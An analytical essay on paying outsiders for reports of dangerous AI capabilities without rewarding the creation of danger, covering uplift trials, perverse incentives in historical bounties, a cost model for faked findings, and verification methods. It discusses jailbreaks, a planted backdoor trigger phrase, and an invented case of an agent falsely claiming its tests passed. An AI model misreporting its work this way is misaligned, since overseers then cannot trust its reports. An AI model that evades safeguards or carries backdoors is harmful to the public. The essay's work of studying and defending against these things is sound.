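# Rewards for reporting dangerous AI capabilities: how to pay for discovery without paying for creation

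## What is a dangerous-capability report, and why pay outsiders for one?

A dangerous-capability report describes a way an AI model could contribute to serious harm, and usually comes from someone outside the company that developed the model. For example, the model might break into computer systems with unusual skill, mislead its users, or help someone work toward a biological weapon. AI developers already pay for some of these reports, and governments or independent organizations could pay for others. The usual method is the bug bounty, which comes from computer security and is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that meet published rules. The finder is the person or team that reports, and the payer is whoever funds the reward.

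A software company that pays for a bug report can usually fix the bug. Evidence that a model can help with a weapon may reveal a problem nobody knows how to fix, and may itself contain dangerous information that nobody should have written down. The payer needs to learn about the capability without paying someone to produce that information.

### Capability, safeguard, behavior

Reports can contain three kinds of finding. A capability finding shows that a model can do something when someone tries to make it. A safeguard finding shows that a measure against dangerous help has failed. That measure might be the model's training to refuse or a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. The typical evidence is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A behavior finding concerns something a model is inclined to do, such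 as giving a false account of its own work, often when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Researchers call such inclinations propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, similarly distinguishes capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviors it may exhibit along the way.

The distinction shows up in measurements. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. It measured their hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, how well their refusals withstood an automated attacker over several turns, and how usable their answers were when they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers once they complied. Across 41 months of releases, knowledge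 rose within every family of models, while resistance changed in different directions in different families. The scores came from an AI judge that marked about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts on a 100-point scale, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the scores themselves. Behavior also seems to be separate. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability, as rated by users' votes, and their safety scores.

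Proving one of these things therefore proves little about the others. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to give a recipe that would never work shows a flaw in the model's safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model has a dangerous capability.

### Why most bounties buy broken safeguards

Most AI bounties aimed at catastrophic misuse pay for safeguard findings. For example, OpenAI's biology program offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests) that defeats a challenge the company set in advance (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). This is convenient for the payer, who can check whether the jailbreak beats the challenge without anyone having to show that the answers would work in a laboratory.

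The other attraction is that a developer can act on the result. OpenAI (2026) lists the problems its broader safety bounty will pay for and offers to consider others case by case if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This preference is common across the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, found that nearly all vendors accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security holes, such as access to another customer's data, but that their treatment of harmful output is inconsistent.

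A capability is hard to repair this way. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that most software patches change a few lines of code and reach users through app stores and automatic updates. A model's knowledge of virology isn't stored in a few lines that a developer could change. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls promising, but nobody can be sure of catching every instance in datasets so large, and filtering comes too late for a model already on sale. Developers also want some of the skills that can be misused. The ability to write good code is commercially valuable, and it is a large part of the ability to attack code.

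Researchers have tried to remove knowledge from models after training, which they call unlearning. According to *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), existing methods often hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and it can come back after harmless further training or after someone compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. Even safeguards are harder to fix than software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) gives the example of images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on a defense.

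A capability finding mostly helps the payer decide whether to strengthen the safeguards around the capability, restrict who can use the model, withdraw it, or warn someone. That can be very valuable, but much of the benefit goes to other people. A security hole usually hurts whoever runs the software and their customers, whereas a model that helps with a weapon endangers people who have never used it. A developer that pays only for what protects its own product will therefore underpay for capability findings, which is one argument for having governments or third parties pay.

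### Uplift

A capability's danger depends on what people could do without it. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with a baseline, which consists of the tools, other models and public information already available to that person.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with a search engine and 10 succeed, while 16 of another 100 succeed with a search engine and the model. The uplift is 16% − 10% = 6 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. If the comparison group used an older, free chatbot and 15 of them succeeded, the uplift would be only 1 percentage point, even though the model's performance hadn't changed.

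In trials, the help that models give novices has varied widely by task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Of the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. On growing cells, one task in the sequence, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This uplift of 13.5 points fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models helped much more with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,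 In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

The laboratory result is also dated. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and traced part of the failure to bad advice from the models. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. Any uplift figure applies only to the model, task, group of people and date of the trial that produced it.

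Uplift is also measured against a baseline, which people who use the word do not always state. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading organizations use the word in conflicting ways: the research institute RAND has counted any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute has looked at help to bad actors, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a deliberately chosen baseline. Novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, to test what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. The trial had few participants and one extreme result, so it provided little evidence. Its comparison is still the right one for a decision about release, though it could not show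 whether AI as a whole has made such work easier.

### Why outsiders

Developers test their own models with red teams, groups that play the attacker. These teams can work before release, know the system well and can keep dangerous results among a few people. Outside finders seldom have any of these advantages. The case for paying them anyway is that they can offer strengths a company cannot easily hire. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists more diverse subject knowledge, new approaches, independence, and greater speed and throughput.

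Subject knowledge matters most in biology, where a layperson can't tell a plausible answer from a useful one. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," the genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt told The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Companies do hire experts on contract, but those experts are less independent. The same article describes how David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for its maker before release and received an alarming plan for an attack. The company added some protections, which Relman thought insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot.

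The number of people a reward can attract is a weaker reason to pay outsiders than it seems. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT, with 20 prizes of $500 in credits, and received 1,500 entries. Patrick Levermore (2023), in a report on AI safety bounties for the research organization Rethink Priorities, quotes one researcher's view that OpenAI learned nothing valuable from the entries, though they did add examples of problems it already knew about. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design. A crowd may still show which known weaknesses people run into most often, which would help developers decide what to fix first.

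### Early history, 2018 to 2023

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes how software bounties grew out of conflict between vendors and outside security researchers. The two sides settled on an arrangement in which researchers got money and vendors got time to fix a flaw before the public heard of it. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports that two 2018 articles suggested something similar for bias in AI.

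*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020), the proposal that later writers cite, recommended that developers pilot bounties for finding bias and safety problems. Brundage and colleagues saw too little incentive, and no formal process, for outsiders to look for these problems. They expected the transfer to be complicated, because programs would need rates of pay, ways to judge entries, rules on disclosure and some protection against perverse incentives. They also saw that a report might merit a reward even if the problem had no ready fix, because accurate warnings are valuable to users.

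Twitter (2021) held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Users had complained that its photo-cropping tool favored white faces, and the company had already studied the tool and published the code. Entrants had a week to find harms that its staff had missed, for a total of $7,000 in prizes. Fortune (2021) reported that they found the tool tended to crop out older people and people in turbans, yarmulkes and hijabs. Entries earned more points if a harm affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this gave nobody a reason to look for harms to small groups, a criticism that applies well beyond cropping. By the end of 2024 Kucenko and colleagues had found only five bias bounty programs, all American, with prize pools of up to $24,000.

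In a report written in the first half of 2023, Levermore considered prizes for findings about catastrophic risks rather than bias. The prizes could reward, among other things, finding capabilities that professional testers had not already found, or getting a model to produce forbidden outputs named in advance. Levermore thought the most promising program was one in which a third party defined thresholds for dangerous capability and paid up to $1 million to anyone who showed a public model crossing them. Such a program would pay for capability findings, unlike the biology bounties that companies have since run. Levermore was also unsure that such bounties would keep doing more good than harm as models improved, and compared their most harmful possible outputs to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

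### Three senses of "creation"

The comparison is apt, but it runs together several things a reward might cause someone to create.

People can create the flaws they report. A programmer could plant a bug in a product and have a friend report it. With AI, a finder could retrain a model to misbehave, or write instructions that practically require it to lie and then report the lie. The result is a manufactured finding, a reported danger that exists only because the finder or an accomplice created it.

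A finder may also build the attack. The weakness was already in the model, but exploiting it takes work, and that work produces a jailbreak or a set of prompts and tools for elicitation (drawing a capability or behavior out of a model). Other people can steal, buy or copy these. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, even between parties that have an interest in testing together. Some of this building is unavoidable, because a finder usually can't demonstrate a weakness without it.

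A finder may use an ordinary prompt, tamper with nothing, and still get a text that would help someone make a weapon. Such a text is an information hazard, meaning true information that can enable harm if it spreads, and it stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the safeguard that failed to block it. Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, gave Levermore the standard argument for bounties. If a model can be misused this way, he said, capable people with bad intentions will probably find out, and a bounty improves the odds that someone well-meaning finds the weakness first. This is a persuasive reason to pay to learn that the weakness exists, but a much weaker reason to pay for the full dangerous text, which the payer may not need.

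### Three sample reports

Three invented reports will serve as test cases from here on.

In **Report A**, a biologist says that a public chatbot gives weapon-relevant help, and encloses transcripts. The biologist judges that a novice could not have got this help from a search engine, but has not tested this. Real disputes are similar. When scientists showed similar transcripts to The New York Times, the companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, and Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. Report A may well be a sound safeguard finding, but as a capability finding it lacks a baseline. The transcripts are also a hazard to whoever stores them.

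**Report B** comes from a security researcher who says that a model finds flaws that other tools miss in widely used software. The evidence is a list of real flaws, and an expert can check each one. It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the researcher's skill in directing it, or whether the other tools were tested fairly. The software also belongs to other people, who do not yet know about the flaws.

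**Report C** comes from an ordinary user of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The user asked for a program and has a transcript in which the agent says it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log shows no test runs. This is a behavior finding, and nothing in it is hazardous to read. But the user has seen this happen only once, after a long conversation, and has sent only the end of that conversation. Earlier instructions in it may have pushed the agent toward that answer.

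## How can a reward produce the danger it is meant to reveal?

The user who sent Report C may have pushed the agent into its false statement without noticing. Others would do it on purpose if the reward were large enough. Economists call a reward that makes a problem worse a perverse incentive, and a bounty for reports about AI can become one in several ways. A finder might create the flaw, turn a crude attack into a usable tool, or hold back a discovery until the price goes up. An insider might plant a flaw or leak somebody else's report. A payer might use the money to buy silence, or cite an unclaimed bounty as proof that a model is safe.

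### Rat tails

The usual illustration of a perverse incentive is an anecdote about cobras that lacks good evidence from the time. In the story, the British government in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred them to collect the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. The economist Horst Siebert took the term "cobra effect" from this story in 2001. A bounty on rats in Hanoi is a better example because a historian has studied the archives.

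In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague into the city from China. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), the historian describes finding their daily counts of dead rats, which began at about 500 and once passed 20,000. The officials offered the public roughly a penny a rat, but asked for only the tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months they noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then discovered that villagers were farming rats for the money, and later that a black market was bringing in tails from all over northern Vietnam. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* notes that the records are incomplete, so nobody can say what share of the tails came from farms.

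Farming rats for their tails is like writing instructions that require an agent to lie, then reporting the lie as a finding. Other tails came from rats in the provinces, which were real but had never been Hanoi's problem. Similarly, a finder could take dangerous text from an unprotected model and submit it as the output of the model the bounty covers.

The officials quite reasonably accepted rat tails because they did not want the hazardous carcasses, but people could supply a tail without killing the rat. Similarly, a payer who would rather not receive instructions for a weapon might accept a heavily redacted transcript, which someone could supply without having discovered a dangerous capability.

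### Insiders

The bounty platform HackerOne employs people to sort incoming reports. One of them, who had access from April 4 to June 23, 2022, contacted seven of HackerOne's customers outside the platform, according to The Stack. The employee used a false identity to offer them flaws that other people had found, and collected a handful of bounties, The Hacker News (2022) reported.

The scheme ended after one customer doubted that a duplicate report was a coincidence and gave HackerOne detailed reasons, according to The Daily Swig's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain*. Duplicates are common because researchers often find the same flaw independently, but the anonymous sender of this one had also used intimidating language. HackerOne identified the employee in under 24 hours and later fired them. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim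 other people's bounties* (2022) reported no sign that anyone had used the stolen flaws in an attack.

Every flaw in the HackerOne case was genuine, so checking whether the findings were real would not have caught the employee. Similarly, someone on an AI developer's staff who knows which requests a classifier fails to block, or which questions a bounty challenge will use, could tell a friend and split the reward. Planting a flaw would be worse. A contractor who writes training examples might include some that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and an accomplice would then claim to have discovered the phrase. The HackerOne employee planted nothing, so the case is evidence only of leaks.

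Leaks would also do more lasting damage with AI than with ordinary software. A stolen bug report is nearly useless to an attacker once the bug is fixed, but a stolen transcript about weapons stays useful even after the model is fixed. A program that collects many such transcripts creates an archive that attackers would want to steal.

### Half a kilogram of plutonium

A finder may start with a real but crude attack and keep working on it because the payer offers more for a finished one. A jailbreak that works once in twenty tries, on a single question, already shows that a safeguard has a flaw. But if a program pays only for a universal jailbreak, as OpenAI's biology program does, the finder has a reason to make the jailbreak reliable and general, which is also what a malicious user would want. The rule can be defended because small failures are common and a developer may not know which of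 them matter until somebody develops them further, but that extra work also produces a tool that did not exist before.

German police had a version of this problem in 1994. On August 10 they seized a suitcase containing 363.4 grams of plutonium from a Moscow flight at Munich airport, and arrested two Spaniards and a Colombian. The smugglers' customers were an undercover policeman and an interpreter from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The following April the magazine Der Spiegel charged that the affair was a setup. It said German agents in Spain had spread word that $276 million was available to anyone who could provide plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times article *German Spy Chief Under Fire Over Alleged Plutonium Sting* (1995). The opposition leader Rudolf Scharping suspected the secret service of having "created a market which they had resolved to combat", according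 to FECL's *Operation Hades*.

A parliamentary inquiry worked on the question for three years and could not agree. Its report, the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses nach Artikel 44 des Grundgesetzes* (1998), contains the majority's findings and the opposition's dissents. Two of the smugglers had brought a small sample of plutonium into Germany on July 9, more than two weeks before they first met the undercover buyer and handed it over. The police could have arrested them at that meeting, but said they held off because they believed more plutonium was already in the country.

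The Social Democrats' dissent relies on secret recordings of the negotiations that followed. One smuggler, Justiniano Torres, proposed to fetch 200 grams from Moscow first. The buyers replied that so little was no use to them and asked why he couldn't bring two or three kilograms at once. They did not take up his offer to hand the material over in Moscow. The two sides settled on $276 million for four kilograms of plutonium and some lithium. When Torres could not afford his flight, the undercover officer gave the group 7,000 marks.

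The majority found no unlawful provocation. In its view the men had made up their minds long before, and at the start they had offered up to 11 kilograms, more than the buyer ever asked for. The majority also thought that buyers bent on incitement would have accepted a quick deal for lithium, which these buyers had avoided. The Munich court that convicted the smugglers had called the agents' pressure intensive but still permissible.

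Der Spiegel's charge looks too strong. Even according to the dissent, the $276 million figure came from haggling in Munich after the sample had arrived. But the sample had already shown that these men could get plutonium, and the buyers' promises and impatience then brought a larger quantity onto a passenger plane. Germany's federal police had been more careful. When they learned in June that the plutonium was still in Russia, they told an informant to break off talks with the group, because continuing would encourage someone to import it. Whoever pays for reports of dangerous AI capabilities could adopt the same rule and stop asking for more once a finder has shown that a safeguard fails.

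It is harder to say whether fake buyers enlarged the nuclear market in general, and the inquiry's experts disagreed. Schaper testified that Germany had no end buyers for smuggled nuclear material, and that informants had given thieves and middlemen unrealistic ideas about its price. Dürr, a physicist at the BND, answered that real offers had always come first. Müller blamed the collapse of controls in the former Soviet Union. The Independent reported that a former head of the BND defended stings by saying that rats do not exist because somebody puts out poisoned bait for them, although in Hanoi some rats did exist because of a bounty.

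### Waiting for a better price

Suppose a payer offers $25,000 for a discovery today, and the finder expects it to earn $50,000 in six months. If someone else reports it or the developer fixes it before then, the finder earns nothing. If the chance of that is x, waiting is worth (1 − x) × $50,000, which is more than $25,000 whenever x is less than one half.

Competition discourages people from delaying a report when many others are looking for the same flaw. It does little when hardly anyone else could recognize the finding, such as a weakness in a model's answers that only a virologist would notice, and delay in those cases may be the most dangerous kind. Capability findings could also become more valuable with time. Someone whose method gets mediocre help from today's model may expect a better answer from its successor, and a higher severity rating as a result. Of the ways a reward can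 produce danger, delayed reporting has the least evidence behind it, partly because people who withhold a finding have no reason to say so. Whistleblower awards that grow with the size of the fraud raise the same worry.

### Hush money

In November 2016 two hackers emailed Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, to say that they had stolen company data and wanted a large payment. They had taken records on about 57 million users. Ten days before the email, Sullivan had testified about Uber's security to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency that was investigating the company over a smaller breach in 2014.

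Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, before it knew their names. In return, they signed agreements to keep the hack secret, which also falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. The appeals court, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, described the agreements as an attempt to recast the hack as "research". Uber reached a preliminary settlement with the FTC without mentioning this second breach, and the public heard of it only in November 2017, after new managers had taken over. Meanwhile, the hackers had broken into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

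A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. During the appeal, a judge asked when a bounty becomes hush money. Courthouse News reported that the prosecutor answered that Uber had raised its usual maximum from $10,000 to $100,000 and that the program's rules excluded what the hackers had done. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Sullivan then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

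A developer might receive Report A a week before an important release, pay the biologist generously, call the payment a bounty, and add a contract forbidding the biologist to discuss the matter with anyone. This would be harder to condemn than Uber's payment, because the developer has a respectable reason for secrecy: the transcripts may be dangerous. A rule against confidentiality would therefore be a poor remedy, and it is more useful to examine what the contract keeps secret. Withholding the text of the transcripts protects the public, but forbidding the biologist to tell any authority that the problem exists mostly protects the developer, and requiring the biologist to sign something false protects only the developer.

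### An unclaimed prize

A developer can also mislead people with a prize it never pays. It can announce a large prize for a jailbreak and, when nobody wins, cite this as evidence that its model is safe. Sometimes that is fair, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many capable people tried to win.

Suppose an observer initially estimates a 50% chance of a serious flaw and thinks any competent finder would have a 20% chance of discovering it if it existed. If ten finders try independently and all fail, the estimate falls to about 10%. If only three try and all fail, it falls to 34%. If nobody tries, it stays at 50%, however large the prize and however long the program has been open. Real finders copy one another's methods, so ten failures should lower the estimate somewhat less than this.

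A developer that wants to cite a lack of successful bounty claims as evidence of safety has to publish the number of serious attempts as well as the number of successes. Even then, the evidence applies only to the behavior the rules covered. A program that pays only for universal jailbreaks, for example, would not be expected to produce reports of an agent that lies to its users.

### When does faking pay?

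A small calculation shows how the size of a reward affects honest and dishonest finders. It is illustrative, and the figures in it are invented. An honest search costs the finder s and succeeds with probability p. If the reward is R, the finder can expect pR, so the search is worth doing only if

R ≥ s / p.

A faker spends k on making the finding. The payer catches the fake with probability q, in which case the faker gets no reward and suffers a penalty worth F, perhaps a fine or a ban from future programs. The faker's expected profit is (1 − q)R − qF − k, and faking fails to pay only if this is zero or less, which means

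R ≤ (k + qF) / (1 − q).

Suppose an honest search costs s = $5,000 and succeeds with probability p = 0.2. Honest finders then need a reward of at least $25,000 to break even on average. Suppose also that a fake costs k = $2,000 to make, the payer catches it with probability q = 0.5, and a faker who is caught loses F = $10,000. To deter fakers, the reward can be at most (2,000 + 5,000) / 0.5 = $14,000, so no reward satisfies both conditions. At $25,000, a faker could expect to make $5,500. If the payer catches nine fakes in ten instead of five, the maximum rises to (2,000 + 9,000) / 0.1 = $110,000. With these costs, q must be at least about 0.66 for any reward to satisfy both conditions.

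The penalty matters a good deal as well:

| Chance of catching a fake (q) | Penalty (F) | Highest reward at which faking does not pay | Enough for honest finders, who need $25,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| 0.9 | $10,000 | $110,000 | Yes |
| 0.5 | none | $4,000 | No |
| 0.9 | none | $20,000 | No |

A payer who deals with anonymous finders, as Uber did, can hardly punish them, and so could catch 90% of fakes and still have no workable reward. Harsh penalties also raise the reward that honest finders need, because payers sometimes mistake honest findings for fakes. If the payer made that mistake with one honest finding in ten and imposed the $10,000 penalty, honest finders would need about $28,900 instead of $25,000.

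Better safeguards make a workable reward harder to set. If flaws become so rare that an honest search succeeds only 2% of the time, the minimum reward is $250,000, well above the $110,000 ceiling. No reward would then work unless the payer caught more than 95% of fakes. A payer who keeps the old reward may stop getting reports because honest finders have quit looking, and mistake the lack of reports for evidence that the model is secure.

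Real people are less calculating than this assumes. Some search because they want credit or are worried, and would accept a reward below s/p. Others would never fake a finding, whatever the reward. The calculation also covers only manufactured findings. Raising q, for instance by repeating a test on a clean copy of the model, would not stop someone from submitting a stolen report of a genuine flaw.

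### Harm from honest finders

The calculation also includes only the finder and the payer, but if material left over from an honest search leaks, it can harm other people.

Suppose that discovering a flaw is worth $200,000 to the public. If an honest search succeeds with probability p = 0.2, it is worth $40,000 on average, or $35,000 after its $5,000 cost. Now suppose each search, successful or not, carries a 1% chance of a leak that does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $50,000, so each search leaves the public $15,000 worse off on average. This is true even if every finder is honest and the payer catches every fake.

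Failed searches can also create danger, because a finder who never qualifies for a reward may still have accumulated hazardous notes. At a 20% success rate, the program causes an average of five searches, and five sets of notes, for every discovery it pays for. To reduce the harm, the payer has to change what finders produce and who can see it. Stricter verification could even increase the harm if the payer demands a more complete version of the dangerous text as proof.

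## How can a payer tell a found capability from a manufactured one?

A payer who catches more manufactured capabilities can safely offer a larger reward. The most direct way to catch one is to reproduce the result without the finder's help, then remove the finder's contributions one at a time and see when the dangerous capability disappears. Reproducing the result can't show who found the capability first, or whether anyone searched for it at all, so the payer needs other methods to establish those facts.

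### Repeating the finding

The payer should first try to reproduce the behavior on the unmodified public model, using a new account. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations or let users save standing instructions, and a finder could use either to push a model into bad behavior. The finder might also have retrained a copy of the model or made up the transcript.

Failure to reproduce a result on a fresh account isn't yet evidence of fraud, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the developer may have updated the model since the finder used it. The payer therefore has to run the prompt repeatedly, and developers that want checkable reports should keep old versions available for testing. A developer can also check its own logs of what the model sent to the finder's account, which settle whether a transcript is genuine but not why the model wrote it. A government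 or charity that pays for reports would need the developer's help to see those logs.

Next, the payer repeats the work without the finder's special tools, further training or expertise, and gives the same task to weaker models. Report B, from the researcher whose model finds flaws in widely used software, is a good case for this. Suppose the payer collects 50 programs, each with one unpublished flaw, and allows the same time and budget in every test. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

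| Who directs the work | Model | Finder's tools | Flaws found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder | New | Yes | 30 |
| The payer's engineer | New | Yes | 26 |
| The payer's engineer | New | No | 12 |
| The payer's engineer | Older and free | Yes | 22 |
| The payer's engineer | Older and free | No | 9 |

The finder's skill added 4 flaws (30 − 26). The tools added 14 with the new model and 13 with the older, free model. With the tools, the new model found 4 more flaws than the older one, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. Most of the danger therefore came from elicitation, and Report B mainly gives new information about the researcher's tools.

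If the older model had found 10 flaws with the tools instead of 22, the tools would have helped the new model find 14 more flaws and the older one only 1 more. This would be a real capability finding, because the new model could use tools that were nearly useless to the older one. The first three rows of the table are the same in both cases, so a payer who doesn't test the older model can't tell the two cases apart.

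A result that depends on elicitation can still be genuine, since attackers can build or copy tools too. It counts as evidence of danger to the public if an attacker could supply whatever the finder supplied. For example, a result that requires retraining the model is strong enough to count if anyone can download and retrain it, but is little evidence of danger if the company lets people use the model only through its website.

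For Report A, the biologist's transcripts, the payer needs to discount what the biologist's expertise contributed. An expert can put much of the answer into the question without noticing, so the payer should find out whether someone without the training would have known what to ask. For Report C, in which an agent claimed to have run tests, the payer needs the missing start of the conversation. If the agent makes the false claim only after being told never to admit a failed test, that instruction is a large part of the cause. The payer would need many runs to measure the instruction's effect properly.

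### Sealed claims

To catch someone who submits other people's findings, as the HackerOne employee did, a payer needs evidence of who knew what, and when.

A cryptographic hash can provide some of the evidence a payer needs. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone who has the document can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash, and changing even a comma gives a different hash. A finder can publish the hash today and the document in six months, and readers can check that the text is the same.

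Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of this kind for flaws that its model Claude finds in open-source software. Here the developer is the finder, and the software's maintainers receive the reports. Each sealed document names the project and the exact version of the code, describes the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it, and records the severity ratings from Claude and an outside security firm. It includes a hash of the file that demonstrates the attack, but not the file itself.

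Anthropic reveals each finding in the ledger in stages. At first it publishes only the hash and its date. Once it has sent the report to the maintainers, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and readers can then download the document and check it against the hash. If the security firm later changes its severity rating, the new rating appears next to the sealed one. Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. Some totals fell in the November 2, 2026 update because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

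A published hash can show that a document existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It is no evidence that the contents are true, that the flaw arose naturally, or that the finder didn't steal it. The documents in Anthropic's ledger include a discovery time, but a hash can't confirm it, because someone could write last year's date in a document and hash it today. Readers also have to trust whoever runs the ledger about the date of publication, unless outsiders keep copies.

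A finder could also seal twenty contradictory guesses and later reveal only the one that came true. Keeping withdrawn hashes on the ledger is a good defense, because readers can count the guesses the finder never revealed. If a claim is very short, a reader can uncover it early by hashing likely sentences until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the document before sealing it.

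Sealing works less well for Report A because there may never be a safe date to publish the transcripts. The biologist could seal them and later show them only to a small panel, which would announce its verdict without publishing them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a sealed claim, the payer has to wait for the evidence. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A finder could use one to show that a program has a flaw while keeping the attack secret.

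Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, did this for old versions of three real programs, including a version of the encryption software OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw. Their system simulates the program step by step on a simple imaginary computer, with the attack as a secret input. The proof establishes that the simulation followed the program's instructions and that a security violation occurred. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that the finder and the vendor could then agree on a flaw's severity before the finder hands it over, so the vendor couldn't play it down afterward to save money. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, showed that such proofs are also practical for programs whose source code is unavailable.

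In March 2026, Google used the method for a real and sensitive claim. Its researchers had designed circuits that a future quantum computer could use to break the cryptography protecting many cryptocurrencies, with about a twentieth as many physical qubits (the basic units of such a computer) as earlier estimates. Google published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits so that others could verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

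Within three weeks of Google publishing its proof, the security firm Trail of Bits had forged a better one. Its paper *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a proof that passed Google's checking software and seemed to show a circuit with fewer than half as many operations as Google's. No such circuit existed. The firm had exploited mistakes in Google's code, which Google then fixed, and Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But nobody could have distinguished the forgery from a real advance by examining the proof. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had reproduced and improved the secret circuits by June, so keeping them secret had delayed others by about two months.

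For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a proof of inference, which shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company publishes the model's general design and a sealed commitment to its weights, the numbers set during training. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the sealed weights produced that answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system intended to handle models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. These proofs are quick to check but expensive to produce. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and put the cost for leading models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable.

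*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof of inference shows only that some set of hidden weights gives the answer, and that trivial weights might give it as well as a real language model's weights.

Even an efficient and sound proof of inference would be of little use to a bounty program. Only someone who holds the weights can produce one, so a finder would need the developer's cooperation, and a cooperative developer can check its logs instead. If the weights are public, the payer can rerun the prompt. More importantly, a person still has to judge whether an answer would help a novice build a weapon, because there is no calculation for that comparable to checking whether a program read memory it shouldn't have.

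### Did anyone search?

A payer who receives no reports needs to know how many people looked. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a search in which each person knows what searching would cost them and decides whether to try. Its main result is that even an unlimited crowd may miss a flaw.

The later version, *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023), has the details. If several people find the flaw, one of them wins the prize at random. People search only if their cost is at most

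c = V × P / N,

where V is the prize, P is the chance that somebody finds the flaw, and N is the expected number of searchers. Each additional searcher lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so people with higher costs drop out.

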